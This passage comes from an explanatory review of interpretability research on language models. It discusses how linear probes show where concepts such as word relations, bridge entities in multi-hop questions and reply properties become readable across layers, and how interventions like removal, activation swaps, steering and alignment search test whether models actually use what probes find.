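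The "reasoning" probe separated questions that require several facts from questions that require one. In Gemma, its score fell below the starting value between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. Palit and colleagues suggest that combining facts takes deeper computation and that the residual stream is temporarily biased towards simple recall. But the two kinds of question came from different datasets, so the probe may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart.

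A concept's belief point can differ from the layer where the concept becomes readable. The probe score is a weighted sum of the raw activation, so it can rise only because the norm of the residual stream grows. It also covers only the positive examples. If the scores of harmless texts rise just as much at layer 22, toxic texts become no easier to distinguish from them. Toxicity could therefore have a belief point near the end of the network and still be easiest to classify in the middle layers.

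Relations between words also seem to be most readable in the middle layers, but the evidence is weak. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) used 1,000 word pairs for each of five classes: synonyms, antonyms, a word with a more general one ("dog" and "animal"), a word with a more specific one ("dog" and "beagle"), and unrelated words. They put each pair into three short neutral sentences, averaged the activations of all the tokens, and trained a linear probe on every layer. No word in the test pairs appeared in the training pairs.

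| Relation | Pythia-70M (6 layers), best layer | GPT-2 (12 layers), best layer | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers), average over layers | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 49% | 54% | 72% | 74% |
| Antonyms | 68% | 73% | 91% | 98% |
| More general word | 54% | 56% | 66% | 75% |
| More specific word | 58% | 64% | 80% | 84% |
| Unrelated | 55% | 68% | 86% | 93% |

For synonyms in Llama, the best layer is only 2 points better than the average one, so it hardly matters which layer is best and the confidence intervals for it are wide. Diera and Scherp also computed a "centre of mass", the average layer number weighted by accuracy, and found it close to the middle for every relation and model. This result is almost guaranteed, because a probe with the same accuracy at every layer has its centre exactly in the middle, even if that accuracy is at chance. If accuracy in a 32-layer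 model jumped from 20% to 100% halfway through, the centre would move only to 67% of the depth.

Averaging over tokens mixes both words with the rest of the sentence, so the profile also can't show at which position the model works out the relation. Averaging can hide a delay because the second word's position might encode "antonym" only after several layers, while the average contains clues from the individual words even in the earliest layers.

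Reading a single position may not always be better than pooling over all of them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the last token's score with the average and maximum scores over all tokens, and found the last token significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. But the pooled scores used a direction that worked poorly away from the last token, at least under maximum pooling, so a probe trained on all positions might have done better.

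### One concept, several peaks

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how seven concepts separate with depth in 35 models. For each concept, Henry used 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not, and took the activation at the last token. The separation at a layer is

S = (distance between the two class averages) / √(average total variance within a class).

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers (numbered from 0), the main peak came at layer 13 for negation, 21 for the order of events, 23 for certainty and moral judgement, 24 for sentiment, 25 for causation and 45 for credibility. This looks like a progression from grammar to judgement. Henry published predictions before the main analysis that included a depth ordering of this kind.

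The prediction failed. The first version of the paper reported a similar order in all the models tested, but the second, from August 2026, couldn't reproduce it. The rank correlation between a model's order and the average order had a median of 0.05 and was positive in only 17 of 29 models. The result depends on how each concept is dated, because a concept has 2.2 peaks per model on average. When Henry used the tallest peak instead of the highest-scoring region, the correlation rose to 0.43. A companion analysis of 17 concepts found a correlation of 0.40. There may well be a loose common order, but a concept's depth in one model poorly predicts its depth in another.

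Credibility, for example, has a small peak at layer 9 of GPT-2 XL as well as the large one at layer 45. The companion analysis places it in the first quarter of the network in 9 of 28 models. Henry suspected that early peaks reflect telltale words and late ones reflect meaning in context, but the directions at both kinds of peak were almost unrelated to the embeddings of words such as "reliable" and "dubious".

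S also measures only how far apart the class averages are relative to the overall spread, which, as Henry acknowledges, is not a measure of linear readability. In the earlier two-entry example, one entry was the sport plus the athlete's fame and the other was just the fame. The class averages are 2 apart and the total variance is 8, so S is 0.71, and a trained probe is right every time. If the two entries contained unrelated noise of the same size instead, S would still be 0.71, but the best probe would be right only 69% of the time. A trained probe may therefore do best at a different layer from the one where S peaks.

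### The direction changes as well

A companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), provides evidence that a concept's direction changes with depth, and this evidence is more direct than the layers' covariance matrices could give. Henry divided each network into regions around the peaks in S and compared the concept direction at the start of a region with the one at its end, computing each direction as the difference between the class averages. Over 29 models and 17 concepts, the average cosine was 0.285, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 cases. Estimation error alone would have left a cosine of about 0.97, so it can't explain the low cosines.

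By contrast, the athlete study's weights from layer 16 worked from layer 6 onwards. A fact that the model retrieves once and then keeps in the residual stream may have a more stable representation than a judgement about a whole sentence.

The rotation may occur because the model rewrites the same feature along a new direction, or because the difference between the class averages consists of different features at different depths. For credibility, hedging words might dominate the difference in early layers, and an overall impression of the source might dominate it later. Each feature could then keep its own direction while the difference between the averages rotates. Henry estimated each layer's direction separately, so the measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

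Henry also tested which layer to extract a direction from, judging each layer by how much separation disappeared when its direction was removed. The layer just after a region did better than the peak layer in 69% of cases. But when the comparison used layers of similar depth, that share fell to 53%, which is no better than chance. The advantage came from going deeper into the network rather than from waiting until the rotation had stopped.

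### Token identity falls and partly recovers

Even the current input token isn't equally readable at every layer. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the token from its own activation, using Wikipedia text and several models, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The token was very easy to identify in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. It became easier to identify in later layers, though not as easy as at the start, and then harder again near the end.

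The middle layers still contain information about the token, because their activations determine the prompt. Later writes to the residual stream have probably overlapped with that information or partly cancelled it, making it harder to recover with a weighted sum.

Rizwan and colleagues tested how readable meaning is at different depths, using standard tasks such as classifying sentences, retrieving documents and rating similarity. In most of these tasks, performance rose through the early layers, fell at around 40–60% of the depth and recovered near the top, so meaning did not become steadily more readable as the wording faded. But models trained to produce sentence embeddings levelled off or improved slowly in that range. Reranking performance stayed almost flat throughout, and clustering generally improved with depth.

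A mid-network dip in a probe's accuracy is therefore ambiguous. If the probe relies partly on particular words, it will do worse where words are harder to read, whether or not the concept is also harder to read. This could partly explain the dip in Gemma-2-2B's reasoning score at 23–54% of the depth.

### Two-step questions

The delay from extra steps is clearest when each step depends on the one before. For example, to resolve "the capital of the country where Michael Jordan was born", the model has to find the country, called the bridge entity, before it can look up the capital.

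The cleanest test with linear probes comes from looped transformers, which run the same few layers repeatedly, so every stored fact becomes available again in each loop. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) used artificial chains of up to 20 steps with a vocabulary of 217 tokens, and trained a separate probe for each loop, layer, step and token position. Entities further along the chain become readable only in later loops, and the model's accuracy on chains of different lengths follows a similar stepwise pattern.

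The results are less clear in ordinary language models. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B (28 layers) and Llama3-8B (32 layers) on questions that take two to four steps to answer. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it also got the individual facts right, which left 233 two-step questions for GPT-J and 609 for Llama. They read activations with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a different prompt and has the model continue the text. An entity counts as decodable if its name appears in the continuation.

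| Two-step questions | Position | Bridge entity, average first layer | Answer, average first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Last token of the subject | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | Last token of the question | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Last token of the subject | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama3-8B | Last token of the question | 11.8 | 10.1 |

The bridge entity appears at the subject several layers before the answer appears at the end of the question, which is the order expected if the model reasons step by step. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) also found the bridge entity mostly in early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes it. The order can reverse in questions with more steps. In four-step questions, Llama's final answer was decodable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was not decodable at the subject until layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order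 inversion and found that it became more common as the number of steps grew.

They conclude that models often recall a likely answer directly. Suppose the question asks for the language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. "French" is so closely associated with the tower that a model could produce it without first identifying the country as France. In that case, the topic of the question explains the early answer, and the model has not yet done any two-step reasoning.

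The method may also make answers appear too early. After insertion, the model runs its remaining layers on the activation, so it can do a lookup that the original layer hadn't done. This matters particularly for the answer at the subject token, which is decodable almost as early as the bridge entity. Continuations from early layers are also noisy, and a common answer can appear by chance in one of the three attempts per question. Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious continuations, and the inversion in Llama's four-step questions remained. Still, an average first decodable layer of 4 doesn't mean a linear probe would succeed at that layer.

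Models trained to answer multi-hop questions may also keep the steps at different token positions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the logit lens to one such model and found the bridge entity at the word for the first relation. The answer became likely at the word for the second relation only in later layers. In contrast, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that only the last input token consistently encoded all the bridge entities of a four-step question, while probes at other positions did poorly. A researcher who probes the wrong token could easily conclude that a model never computes the intermediate step.

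### Properties of a reply that doesn't exist yet

Some output concepts are properties of a whole reply, such as its length or whether it will be correct. Researchers usually probe for them at the last token of the prompt. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six such properties in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Length and the number of reasoning steps were most readable in middle layers. The animal a story would feature and the answer to a multiple-choice question were most readable in late layers. The correctness of the coming answer was about equally readable at every layer after the first few.

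Dong and colleagues used small MLPs as probes, so these profiles do not strictly measure linear readability. They argue that the rise in accuracy after the initial layers reflects learned computation and not simple correlations in the embeddings. However, accuracy at the last prompt token typically starts at chance, as it does at "of" in the running example, and attention that only copied the question's topic would produce the same early rise.

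The activation at this position depends only on the prompt. If a model samples ten replies to one question and half of them are wrong, the probe receives the same vector ten times and can't distinguish the right replies from the wrong ones. It can only predict how the model tends to respond to that question. The useful baseline is therefore a predictor given the same question but not the activations.

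Kazei (2026) made this comparison in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, using 784 factual questions and the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. Kazei trained a linear probe on the last prompt token at every layer. The baselines used the question's words, its topic, a label for its expected difficulty, and surface features such as length. The table shows the best layer's gain over the best baseline, in percentage points.

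| What the probe predicts | Gain over the best baseline | Where accuracy is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | +2.4 | Middle layers |
| Correct answer, events before the training cut-off | +3.0 | Middle layers |
| Correct answer, obscure facts only | −2.5 | No clear peak |
| Refusal instead of a wrong answer | +7.4 | Last layer |

For correctness, the gains are no larger than the variation between test sets, and choosing the best of 29 sets of activations slightly favours the probe. Topic and expected difficulty therefore explain nearly everything the probe detects about correctness in Qwen. Refusal, by contrast, becomes steadily more readable with depth, and the activations add information beyond the question's text. But at the last layer the activation is one matrix multiplication away from the first word of the reply, and Qwen's refusals often open with "As". The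 late peak may partly reflect that the model is about to output this word.

The results don't hold for every model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correctness probe beat the same kinds of baseline by 21 to 25 points on two other question sets, and most of the advantage remained when Kazei left out refusals. A larger Qwen model did not close the gap. Kazei notes that Llama's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong, which might have made information about correctness more prominent.

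Two other studies show how much the choice of baseline matters. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks and predicted whether its first attempt would pass the tests. The AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone, and was still 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and length is only a rough measure of difficulty. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a difficulty baseline using four features, such as the number of premises, beat every probe at the position before the answer when tested on new kinds of data. Di Cicco also tested only layers 29 to 36 of 36, where accuracy was almost flat, so the study doesn't show whether the signal appears in early layers.

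Reply length can also be partly predicted from the prompt's wording. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of how long Llama-3.1-8B's replies to school maths problems would be. Always guessing the median was off by an average of 58.7 tokens, a regression on the prompt's words and length by 50.5, and a linear probe by 42.3, so the prompt's text accounts for half of the probe's improvement over the median. Sampling ten replies per question showed that no predictor could get much below 35, because the model's replies to the same question vary that much. The probe used all layers, so the result doesn't show at which layer reply length becomes readable.

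Rhyme is a case where the prompt determines the concept almost directly. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets and trained linear probes to predict the final word of the second line before the model had written any of that line. Probes at the last word of the first line peaked in early layers, which is unsurprising because that word fixes the rhyme. Probes at the following line break also did well in the largest models, though attention may simply have copied the rhyme there. But in ordinary text, probes for a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies at any layer, so future words are evidently not readable in general.

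### Why the first layer above a threshold is a poor date

Many studies count a concept as readable from the first layer at which a probe passes a fixed accuracy. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) uses a 90% threshold for a probe that sorts exam questions into six categories, from simple recall to creative tasks. The probe first passed 90% at layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 of 32 in two Llama-based models and layer 11 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B.

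These numbers depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. In the constructed example where every layer adds the same amount of evidence from layer 1, accuracy passes 80% at layer 3, 90% at layer 7 and 95% at layer 11, although those layers do nothing different from the others. If the evidence starts only at layer 5, accuracy passes 90% at layer 14, nine layers after the model began adding evidence for the concept.

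A threshold can also make a concept seem readable at too early a layer. Exam questions that ask for creative work often contain verbs such as "design", and Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute the above-chance accuracy at the first layers to such surface cues. A probe that starts well above chance can reach 90% after little further computation by the model. At the last token, the probe may also reach the threshold at the layer where attention copies in a result that the model computed earlier at another position.

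The range of layers over which a probe comes to outperform a text baseline is more informative than a single crossover layer, especially if researchers report the range for several token positions. Sometimes even a range can't show where a concept becomes readable. When Kazei probed Qwen3-1.7B for correctness on obscure questions, nearly every layer scored within one standard deviation of the best.

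## Does the model use what an early probe finds?

Only an intervention can provide evidence that the model uses what a probe reads. In the athlete study, for example, swapping the sport component between two prompts changed the answer. Researchers can intervene by removing a direction, swapping its value between two inputs, adding a vector, or searching for a direction whose swap has the intended effect.

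### Removing, swapping and adding

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1, so that v·h is the activation's component along v. Removing the direction gives h − (v·h)v. A swap replaces the component with the one from another input. If h_A is Michael Jordan's activation and h_B is Babe Ruth's, the swap turns Ruth's into

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Adding a vector, or steering, gives h + αd, where the researcher chooses the vector d and the strength α.

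These edits have different effects on the earlier two-entry stream. Its first entry is sport plus fame, where sport is +1 for basketball and −1 for baseball, and its second entry is fame alone. If Jordan's fame is 3 and Ruth's is 2, their activations are (4, 3) and (1, 2). The probe that subtracts fame has v = (1, −1)/√2. Suppose later layers also read sport by subtracting the second entry from the first, and read fame from the second entry.

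| Edit to Ruth's activation | Result | Sport reading | Fame reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| Remove the component along v | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Swap in Jordan's component along v | (2, 1) | +1 | 1 |
| Swap in Jordan's first entry | (4, 2) | +2 | 2 |
| Add (2, 0) | (3, 2) | +1 | 2 |

Ruth's component along v is −0.71 and Jordan's is 0.71, so the first swap adds 1.41v, or (1, −1). This gives the right sport but halves Ruth's fame, because the probe's weights point in a different direction from the one that encodes the sport. Adding (2, 0), the difference between the averages of equally famous basketball and baseball players, changes only the sport. The second swap, which copies Jordan's first entry, also copies some of his fame and produces a sport reading that no real athlete has. All three edits pass if researchers check only whether the model now answers "basketball".

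### Learning a direction from intervention outcomes

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search, which needs no probe. The method starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activation's coordinates. It runs the model on two inputs, rotates both activations, copies one or more rotated coordinates from the first to the second, rotates the second back and runs the remaining layers on it. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the model's weights, to bring the output closer to what it should be for the second input if the concept had the first input's value.

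Their example is a small network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the two hidden entries add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden entries of about (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should therefore change the answer from "false" to "true". Copying the first hidden entry from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If both hidden layers are first rotated back by 20 degrees, and the result is rotated forward again after copying, the hidden entries become (0.60, 1.28). Their sum is 1.88, and the answer changes to "true". The network does use the first input, but along a direction that matches neither hidden entry.

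A search this flexible can succeed even when the subspace it finds does not encode the concept. Geiger and colleagues found rotations that produced the desired answers in very wide untrained networks, though not in small ones. They also found a subspace in layer 9 of 12 in BERT that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, and swapping its values between inputs produced the desired answer every time. But the subspace held little more than the identities of the two words.

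This matters for early layers, where the activation identifies the athlete before the model has retrieved the sport. If the search is allowed to copy enough dimensions at layer 1, it can replace "Babe Ruth" with "Michael Jordan", and the model will answer "basketball". This would also change the model's answer about the athlete's birth year, so asking about other facts can reveal the swap.

### Amnesic probing

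In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known early test of whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, and repeated both steps on what was left until no classifier did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with the effect of removing an equal number of random directions.

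The table shows results for the last layer, with each word visible to BERT. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
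| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase more accurately than grammatical relations, but removing the information about phrase starts did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property harmed word prediction. The comparison with random removals matters most in the first row, because deleting nearly all of the activation destroys word prediction whatever the deleted directions encode.

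The layers where removing a property did the most damage also differed from those where probes read it best. With the words visible, probes could read the broad part of speech with more than 80% accuracy in every layer, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. With the words hidden, removing it was especially damaging around layer 3, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. A model can therefore rely heavily on a property in an early layer even when a probe reads it poorly there.

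Later layers also tended to recover information removed from early ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed the part of speech of visible words from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points after removals in the upper half of the network. The method deletes only what a linear classifier can read, so later layers can rebuild the property from what remains.

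Removal can also show that the model uses only part of what a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* broke down a truth probe at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features, while the model was instructed to answer falsely. The model's answer was sensitive to some of the features that the probe weighted heavily. Removing 16 to 54 of these changed 13–27% of the true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of heavily weighted features outside this group changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Most of the features with the largest probe weights were not the ones that affected the answer.

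### Moving a birth year

Experiments on birth years provide some of the best evidence that models use facts that a probe can read in early layers. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found directions in Llama 2 activations that vary with the year the model gives for a person's birth. Adding such a direction about 30% of the way through the 13B model changed its answer for the philosopher Karl Popper from 1902 to years such as 1929, 1957 and 1968, depending on how strongly the direction was added. Across 100 people not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between this strength and the stated year averaged 0.84.

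The same edits also changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of that is reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But edits to one numerical property also affected less closely related ones, and in the 7B model these side effects were nearly as large as the intended effects. Some of the directions may therefore encode something as general as "a larger number".

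Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used the same kind of data to test how the way a probe is trained affects the result of an intervention. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", about people born between 1900 and 1999, so that the next token gives the decade. At the final name token in layer 8 of 32, they compared the directions found by ordinary regression, ridge regression (which penalizes large weights) and distributed alignment search.

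They swapped the component along each direction between pairs of people. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between the model's expected decade after the swap and the true decade of the person the component came from.

### Why unregularized probes favour quiet directions

Their explanation uses the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Let z be an activation's coordinate along one component and f the birth year, both with their averages subtracted. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the regression splits into a separate problem for each component. The weight w on this component minimizes

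sum of (wz − f)² + λw².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w × (sum of z² + λ) = sum of zf,

and dividing both sides by the number of examples, n, gives

w = cov/(variance + λ/n).

Here cov is the covariance of z with the birth year, and the variance is of z. Ordinary regression has λ = 0, so it divides the covariance by the variance alone.

In a finite sample, a component z that is unrelated to birth year f still has a small covariance with it, typically about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of z and f. Ordinary regression divides this covariance by the variance σ_z², giving z a weight of about σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks. Ridge regression adds λ/n to the variance before dividing, so the weight goes to zero as σ_z does.

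The next table works this out for two invented components, with 8,000 examples and birth years scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

| Component | Variance | Covariance with birth year | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to birth year | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the unrelated component gets more than four times the weight of the related one. Activations barely vary along the unrelated component, so it hardly affects the probe's predictions, but it largely determines the probe's direction. A swap along that direction transfers only about 5% of the difference between two people along the related component, so the probe can predict the birth year well and still be almost useless for changing it.

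### What happened in Llama-2-7B

| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Learned from interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unregularized probe has the lowest probe loss (its mean squared error in predicting birth years), but its intervention loss of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. The ridge and learned directions roughly halve the intervention loss, reducing the typical error from 3.7 decades to 2.7 and 2.5, respectively. The learned direction has the largest effect on the answer even though it predicts birth years worst of the three.

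Emneby and colleagues also ran distributed alignment search on only the 100 components with the largest weights in the unregularized probe, and found no combination that changed the answer. The ridge probe largely ignores the component with the greatest variance, which has about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction. As λ increases, the ridge direction turns towards the learned direction, but it turns away if λ becomes too large.

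The weakest part of the study is that all the figures in the table come from the data used to fit the probes. In one check with an 80/20 split, the unregularized probe's loss was 0.05 on the training part and 0.38 on the test part, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. The unregularized probe therefore decodes best only on names it was fitted to. A held-out test would have favoured the ridge probe without any intervention, so the failure in Llama is partly due to overfitting 4,096 weights to 8,000 examples.

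They also chose λ from about a dozen values by comparing intervention loss, and trained the learned direction on the same loss. This makes both the ridge probe and the learned direction look somewhat better than they would on new pairs, although choosing a single number leaves the ridge probe little room to overfit. The ridge probe's closeness to the learned direction is more convincing, because each candidate ridge probe was trained only to decode.

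Stronger evidence that held-out accuracy isn't enough to show that a model uses what a probe finds comes from a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. The unregularized probe predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe but had virtually no effect on the output. However, these activations came from the end of the network, and 92% of the probe's squared weight lay on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling noise can't explain this, since the main analysis used every possible sequence up to a fixed length. The direction may be a by-product of the final LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and so removes almost all variation along one direction.

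Even with these weaknesses, the Llama result is good evidence that the model uses some of the birth-year information present at the name by layer 8. Swaps worked best at that layer in a comparison of layers. The remaining loss doesn't show how much the ridge and learned directions miss, because the target is the true birth decade, which Llama doesn't know for everyone. Swapping the whole activation would show how low the loss could go. The derivation also covers only regression on numerical labels, while most probes for categories such as sports use logistic regression.

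Models also use information from early layers when they process drug names. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented names such as "dimicillin" and found that models often treated them as real antibiotics. They swapped activations in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and traced the effect to the early and middle layers. This shows that early layers help to turn a word ending into a category, which doesn't require the model to recall anything about a particular drug.

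### Readable steps that the answer bypasses

Darade and Thorat (May 2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to convert numbers to other bases. The network stored quantities that a probe could read at one position but built its answer from something else, so improving the probe would not have helped. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at 0. In base 16, 255 has two digits, both equal to 15, so the answer is 15 for positions 0 and 1, and 0 for position 2.

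The textbook method is to compute B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. The networks answered 99.8% of held-out questions correctly, and the intermediate results seemed to appear where this method would need them. At the token for D, which comes after N and B, a linear probe recovered the power of B at layer 0 with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient at layer 2 with an R² of 0.96. A regression on the three input numbers reached only 0.25 for the power and 0.50 for the quotient. However, probes could also recover much of both quantities from untrained networks.

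Darade and Thorat then changed only what the answer positions read from the token for D. In attention, a position's keys determine how much weight it gets, and its values determine what it contributes. They replaced the keys and values at D with those from another prompt. If the answer depended on the quotient stored there, keys and values from a prompt with a different N should have changed the answer.

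| What differed in the other prompt | Answer stayed the same | Answer switched to the other prompt's |
|---|---|---|
| The number N | 100% | 0% |
| The base B | 100% | 0% |
| The digit position D | 0% | 99.8% |

The answer positions were receiving only which digit the question asked for, and they received it early. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% when their attention to D was blocked in layers 4 to 9, but fell to 35% when it was blocked in layers 1 to 9. When Darade and Thorat kept only about a fifth of the candidate attention connections, the networks still answered 93% of questions correctly, and N, B and D reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes.

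The networks may still divide N by a power of B once the answer positions have all three inputs, since the study didn't analyze that computation. Its narrower conclusion is well supported, because the swap replaced everything the answer positions read at D and so didn't depend on any probe's direction. Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotient appears at D because all positions share the same weights. Layers that help compute the answer at the end of the prompt could produce related quantities at other positions, even if no later computation uses them.

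### Later layers can hide an early edit

An edit at layer 5 of 32 has to persist through another 27 layers to affect the answer. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that in models where each layer partly cancels the one before, this cancellation may be why steering often needs unnaturally large vectors. When *Stories in Space* (2026) added a happiness probe's weights at layer 8, the concept became stronger there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output.

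Other components may also make up for a removal, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main circuit for a task and then looks for components that become important only once that circuit is gone. If such backups exist, removing an early concept may leave the answer unchanged even when the model normally uses that concept.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent repair comes from opposition that was already present before the removal. Suppose an early layer adds 10 to the score for "basketball", and a later head subtracts 40% of whatever the early layer adds. The net contribution is 6. Removing what the early layer adds also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 6, as if something had restored the other 4. In tests on four models, 68 of 81 later directions followed a proportional rule of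 this kind. On this account, removal understates what the early layer writes but correctly measures its net effect on the answer.

Edits often work better at later layers than at the layer where a probe does best. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni and found that adding a vector at the layer where a probe read emotion best had no more effect than adding a random one. Steering worked best at about 50–75% of the network's depth. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) edited a signal related to how unusual a sentence's structure was for its verb. The edits had no systematic effect at layer 10 and a clear one at layer 15, although probes could read the sentence structure earlier. This is weaker evidence of a gap between where a probe can read a variable and where the model uses it, because the structure and the edited signal are different variables.

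The birth-year edits worked at much earlier layers than this, probably because they were made at the name's position in the prompt. Later layers copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, so an edit at the name has to come before the copying. Steering the tone of a reply doesn't have that constraint, and a vector added late has fewer layers to pass through.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

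A successful edit can also be misleading if it creates an activation that no real prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when every copied value comes from a real activation. For example, if the activations for one category fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, two of them could be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of one into the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The paper also reports unnatural activations after three common kinds of intervention in real models. These are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can also activate computations that normal inputs never trigger.

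Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network in which this happens. It turns an input x into three hidden entries, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output equals x. Neither of the first two entries normally contributes to the output, because the first is unused and the second is always zero. If we take the component along the direction halfway between these two entries from an input of 5 and swap it into an input of 1, the hidden entries change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output still becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

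They found the same problem in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to choose between two names. Replacing the layer 8 MLP's activation along a learned direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but replacing the whole activation didn't reduce it at all. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same removal lowered the effect of a direction in the residual stream only from 141% to 128%. They argue that residual-stream edits are less prone to this illusion, which makes the birth-year swaps more trustworthy than similar swaps inside an MLP would be.

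A failed edit at an early layer doesn't show that the concept is absent. The probe may have found an ineffective direction, the edit may have been too small, the model may already have copied the fact to another token, or later layers may have restored it. Heinzerling and Inui tried to get around these problems by editing five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once. Editing this widely makes a real effect easier to detect but harder to attribute to one layer.

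A failed edit is most informative when another edit succeeds at the same layer and token. Emneby and colleagues could attribute the failure to the unregularized probe because edits along the ridge and learned directions both shifted the birth year, while an edit along the unregularized probe's direction didn't. If every direction had failed, they couldn't have told whether the model never uses the concept, uses it at another position, or rebuilds it in later layers.
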